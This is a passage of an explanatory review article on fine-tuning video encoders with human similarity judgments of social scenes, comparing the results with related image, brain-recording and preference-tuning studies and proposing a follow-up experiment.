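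They call the method behavioral geometric supervision because it uses people's behaviour in the task as the target for the encoder's geometry. Training with LoRA changes only about 1.9 million of TimeSformer's 123 million parameters, and one run with V-JEPA 2.1 took about two and a half hours on a single GPU.

### How close the encoders came

The main measure is explained variance, the squared rank correlation between the encoder's similarities and people's across all pairs of held-out clips. The table also shows how often each encoder's odd one out matched a participant's, for which chance is 33 percent.

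| Encoder | Explained variance, before → after | Same odd one out, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 → 0.165 | 63.9% → 70.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 → 0.172 | 60.1% → 71.7% |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 → 0.162 | 63.6% → 74.5% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 → 0.124 | 66.8% → 64.6% |
| CLIP, averaged over seven frames | 0.127 → 0.156 | 69.4% → 67.8% |

Explained variance rose for all five encoders and nearly tripled for V-JEPA 2.1. The odd-one-out results are less consistent, since VideoMAE and CLIP got slightly worse. With 368 judgments, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so these declines may be noise. The paper also gives conflicting figures for odd-one-out accuracy before fine-tuning, so explained variance is the safer measure.

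Before any fine-tuning, the best predictor of people's judgments was a language model given captions of the clips. Garcia and Isik used 22 language models to turn one-sentence captions into lists of numbers, then compared those lists in the same way. The best language model scored 0.134, while the best untuned video encoder scored 0.124. They interpret this as a gap in video models' grasp of social scenes, because participants watched the clips without captions. But the captions were written by people asked to describe the actions and interactions in each clip, so they already contained much of the social interpretation. The difference also appears only between the best models, since the typical caption model and the typical video encoder both scored about 0.09.

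As a control, Garcia and Isik trained V-JEPA 2.1 to reproduce the similarities between captions instead of those in people's judgments. It reached 0.123, about as well as could be expected, since the captions themselves reach only 0.134. The same encoder reached 0.165 when trained on human judgments, which is good evidence that the judgments contain information about the scenes that one-sentence captions leave out.

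The choice of loss mattered less. V-JEPA 2.1 reached 0.158 with the triplet loss alone, 0.131 with the RSA loss alone and 0.165 with both. With TimeSformer, combining the losses also did slightly better than the triplet loss alone, even when the triplet-only version had extra comparisons to make up for the missing RSA loss (0.162 against 0.157). These differences are small and come from 50 clips, so they are weak evidence that the RSA loss is needed.

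Garcia and Isik compare these scores with a reliability ceiling of 0.213. To estimate it, they split people's votes into two random halves, measured how well the halves agreed, corrected for the smaller samples and squared the result. V-JEPA 2.1 went from 27 to 77 percent of the ceiling, and they describe such results as near-ceiling.

That description is probably too generous. The 0.213 figure estimates how well a second set of human judgments, as large and as noisy as the first, would match the first. An encoder that captured people's average perception exactly could do better because it would add no noise. Under the standard assumptions of test theory, such an encoder's maximum score is the corrected correlation, about 0.46, rather than its square. The fine-tuned encoders therefore predict the data almost as well as another small group of participants would, but they may still miss much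 of what people agree on.

### New ratings and moving shapes

Other people had already rated the 250 clips on five scales: how intimate the interaction is, how positive (valence), how energetic (arousal), how much one person dominates, and whether the people are communicating. Garcia and Isik tested for transfer by training a simple linear model to predict these ratings from an encoder's representations. They had not used the ratings in fine-tuning, so any improvement must come from the similarity judgments.

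In the first version of the study, which used TimeSformer, predictions of valence and dominance improved most, those of communication improved modestly and those of arousal hardly changed. The revised version used V-JEPA 2.1 and again found some transfer, but predictions of whether people are communicating got worse. The paper suggests that participants rely on these social qualities when they judge similarity, which would explain why an encoder learns them. This is reasonable for valence, but the results for communication suggest that the benefit depends on the encoder. The test is also narrower than the paper's term "out-of-distribution" implies. The questions were new, but the clips came from the same collection as those used for fine-tuning.

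The test with moving shapes is much further from the training data. PHASE is a set of animations in which two coloured shapes move around a space with walls and objects, helping, hindering or ignoring each other. The task is to classify each relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial.

| Method | Correct on 100 held-out animations |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| VisualRNN, an earlier model that uses only pixels | 48% |
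| V-JEPA 2.1 before fine-tuning | 55% |
| SocialGNN, which receives the shapes' exact positions and speeds | 76% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 after fine-tuning | 81% |
| SIMPLE, which infers goals by simulating the physics | 83% |
| Average agreement between people | about 83% |

The paper calls this zero-shot accuracy, which normally means the model had no training on the task. Here that is true only of the encoder, because Garcia and Isik trained a classifier on 400 PHASE animations to predict the three labels from its representations. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning made the relationships between shapes easier to read out, but not that the encoder could name them unaided.

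The 95 percent confidence interval for the fine-tuned encoder runs from 72 to 87 percent, so the improvement over 55 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the lead over SocialGNN could be. The animations contain no faces, bodies or kitchens, so the encoder can't have relied on recognising familiar objects. The largest gain was on adversarial relationships.

Fine-tuning did not harm ordinary action recognition. On UCF101, a set of videos of 101 actions, a linear classifier using TimeSformer's representations was 95.8 percent accurate before fine-tuning and 95.7 percent after. With V-JEPA 2.1, accuracy rose from 78.2 to 80.3 percent. Garcia and Isik also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced V-JEPA 2.1. Before fine-tuning, these were often one person's torso or limbs. Afterwards, the influence was spread more evenly across faces, hands and both people. Their examples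 are the five clips where the maps changed most, so the typical change is smaller.

### Whose sense of similarity?

Garcia and Isik recruited their participants through a US university's research platform, and their average age was 19.5. A hug between colleagues, or a child looking away from an adult, may mean something different to a viewer in Seoul or to a 60-year-old. The method also averages everyone's choices, so an encoder learns the majority view even where people disagree for good reasons. It can also learn a group's social stereotypes, much as reward models have shifted who appears in generated videos.

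All the clips come from one dataset, Moments in Time, and some activities are much more common than others. Of the 250 clips, 21 show crying, 18 laughing, 18 drumming and 18 brushing. Participants had to focus on what people were doing, so they probably grouped drummers with drummers, and part of an encoder's score could come from recognising the activity. Activity recognition wouldn't explain the results on moving shapes, but it makes the main score harder to interpret. A stricter test would use clips of a single activity, such as conversation, that differ only in whether the people are arguing, flirting or consoling each other.

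Garcia and Isik tested only encoders, which is the study's most important limit for video generation. Their results provide no evidence that behavioral geometric supervision would make a generated quarrel or embrace more convincing.

### Similarity judgments for still images

The idea of training on similarity judgments comes from work on images. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) showed people a reference image and two variations, all generated from the same prompt, and asked which variation was more like the reference. They started with 100,000 sets of three images and, over ten rounds, kept only those on which everyone agreed. This left 20,019 sets with about seven votes each.

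They then used LoRA to train three image encoders together, with a loss much like the triplet loss above and a margin of 0.05. The trained encoders matched human judgments 96.2 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for one of the strongest encoders before training. LoRA also worked better than changing all the weights, which supports Garcia and Isik's choice of light fine-tuning.

The gap between 96 percent for *DreamSim* and about 71 percent for V-JEPA 2.1 is weak evidence of which method works better. The *DreamSim* task is a choice between two images, so guessing would score 50 percent. Fu, Tamir and colleagues also discarded about 80 percent of their sets, including every one on which people disagreed, because they wanted almost automatic judgments. Judgments of social scenes are rarely that automatic, and removing the disputed scenes would remove many of the most interesting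 ones.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues worked with broader categories in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which was published in *Nature* in November 2025. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), Lampinen and Greff illustrate the problem with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people say the starfish is the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

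The researchers had millions of human odd-one-out judgments, but these covered fewer than 2,000 object images. According to Lampinen and Greff, powerful models trained directly on so few images overfit at once and forget much of what they could do. The solution had three steps:

1. They froze a strong image model and trained only a small adapter on the human judgments. This "teacher" picked the same odd one out as people 61.7 percent of the time, close to the limit of 66.7 percent set by human disagreement.
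2. The teacher labelled sets of three drawn from about a million other images, producing millions of simulated judgments.
3. They trained other image models, the "students", on these simulated judgments.

On a new set of human judgments about broadly different categories, the original models matched people's majority choice 36 to 57 percent of the time, and the students matched it 66 to 69 percent of the time. Individual people matched it 62 percent of the time. The students can score higher than individual people because they predict the majority's answer, and any one person may disagree with the majority.

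The students improved at other tasks too. Given a single labelled example of each category, they classified new images better than the original models in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy on a set of photographs that image models often misclassify rose by up to 9.5 points. The evidence of general usefulness is weaker for video, where the effect on action recognition was small or absent.

Garcia and Isik trained on only 200 clips, far fewer than the number Lampinen and Greff consider too small for direct training. LoRA seems to have kept the encoders from forgetting action recognition, but 200 clips can cover only a small part of social life. Garcia and Isik suggest using their fine-tuned encoder to label larger video collections, which would follow the teacher-and-student approach. However, a video teacher with clear gaps could pass them on to every student model trained on its labels.

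### Learning from brain recordings

Brain recordings also provide information about how people perceive social scenes, without requiring anyone to answer questions. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva, 2025) used brain recordings from six people watching the sitcom *Friends*, focusing on the superior temporal sulcus, a region that responds to social interaction.

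Their model, TVLT, takes in video and sound together. They trained a separate version for each of the six viewers. Each version received about 12 seconds of an episode and predicted the activity in that region at the end of the clip, and training reduced the squared difference between predicted and recorded activity. The recordings were noisy. Policzer and colleagues had planned to keep only the points in the brain that responded reliably across viewers, but their usual threshold left some viewers with no data, so they lowered it.

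After training on three seasons, the models predicted brain activity during the fourth season better than before. Training on the same episodes without the brain data made no significant difference, so the recordings contributed to the improvement. The models also became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even with all clips from *Friends* removed from the test. But they did not improve at recognising emotion and sentiment in videos of people talking to a camera, and some scores fell.

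Brain-tuning therefore helped with material close to what the model was trained on, whereas the odd-one-out judgments helped with material as different as moving shapes. Similarity judgments look more promising for this reason, and they are also much cheaper to collect than brain scans. But the two studies used different models and tests, and data from six viewers of one sitcom are limited evidence about brain-tuning in general.

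### Does preference tuning change what a generator represents?

None of these studies tests Garcia and Isik's claim about preference learning. A test would measure how closely a video generator's or reward model's representations of social scenes match human judgments before and after preference tuning. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although several studies come close.

The most relevant study is *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), in which Meral, Oktay and colleagues examined generators trained with reinforcement learning on reward scores. They took the models from before this training and added vectors to their internal activations, using the same vectors for every prompt and random seed. In six image generators, this recovered 90 to 96 percent of the increase in reward from full training. In two video generators, it recovered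 90 and 112 percent, so in one case it beat full training.

This fits the view that preference tuning leaves much of a model's internal arrangement unchanged. Adding the same vector to every representation preserves the straight-line distances between them, but it can change their cosine similarity, which Garcia and Isik use. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Later layers can also respond to the shift in ways that alter distances. More importantly, Meral and colleagues showed that a constant shift is enough to raise the reward, but ordinary preference tuning may also make other changes.

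Research on language models provides a similar hint. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict which answers people prefer. Accuracy usually differed by less than 3 percent between the original and the preference-tuned model, so most of the relevant information was there before tuning. But this study, too, measured which answers people prefer, not which ones they consider alike.

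In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) ran an odd-one-out test on Stable Diffusion. They added noise to photographs of objects, had the model begin to remove it, and recorded the activity in each layer. The odd one out computed from the best layers of three versions matched people's choice 43 to 45 percent of the time, where guessing gives 33 percent and human disagreement sets a limit of about 67 percent. These generators made attractive pictures, yet their representations matched people no better than those of models trained on far fewer images. This is good evidence that a generator can produce high-quality output without having especially human-like representations, at least for still images of objects.

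In *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, Bang, Chung and Kim (2026) compared the layers of several video generators with brain recordings of ten people watching three-second clips. Their main model, Helios, continues a video from its opening seconds. They then strengthened one of eight layers at a time while Helios generated new videos, and had five people choose between the results in 720 comparisons. The better a layer predicted brain activity, the more people tended to prefer the videos made by strengthening it (correlation 0.75).

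That correlation is based on eight layers, and both measures were highest in the early-to-middle ones. Any other property that peaks there would also correlate with people's choices. The study does suggest a link between human-like representations and preferred videos, but it changes how much a layer contributes and measures preference, which leaves open whether training on preferences changes the layers.

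The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because most of the materials exist. Researchers could take Wan 2.1 before and after Flow-DPO, add the same noise to each of the 250 social clips, and record every layer's activations as the model starts to remove the noise. They could choose the best layer and noise level on the 200 training clips, then measure explained variance on the other 50. A third copy of the model, trained for the same length of time on only the preferred videos, would show whether any change comes from the comparisons or from more training.

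The same test would work for a reward model. VideoReward started from Qwen2-VL-2B, so researchers could compare the two directly. Garcia and Isik have already tested a newer model from the same series, Qwen3-VL-2B, which reached 0.128 when given both the frames and the caption.

It would also be important to measure more than how far the representations have moved. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models for text, points out that staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee that useful information survives. A generator's representations could move very little and still lose the distinction between play-fighting and real fighting, or move a long way without becoming more or less human-like.

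If the scores before and after tuning were about the same, that would be the first direct support for Garcia and Isik's claim. A higher score after tuning would mean that people's preferences between videos reflect some of their social perception, and a lower score would reveal a harm that current benchmarks don't measure. Researchers could then try the reverse, training a generator's layers on odd-one-out judgments and asking new raters whether the quarrels and embraces it generates look more convincing.
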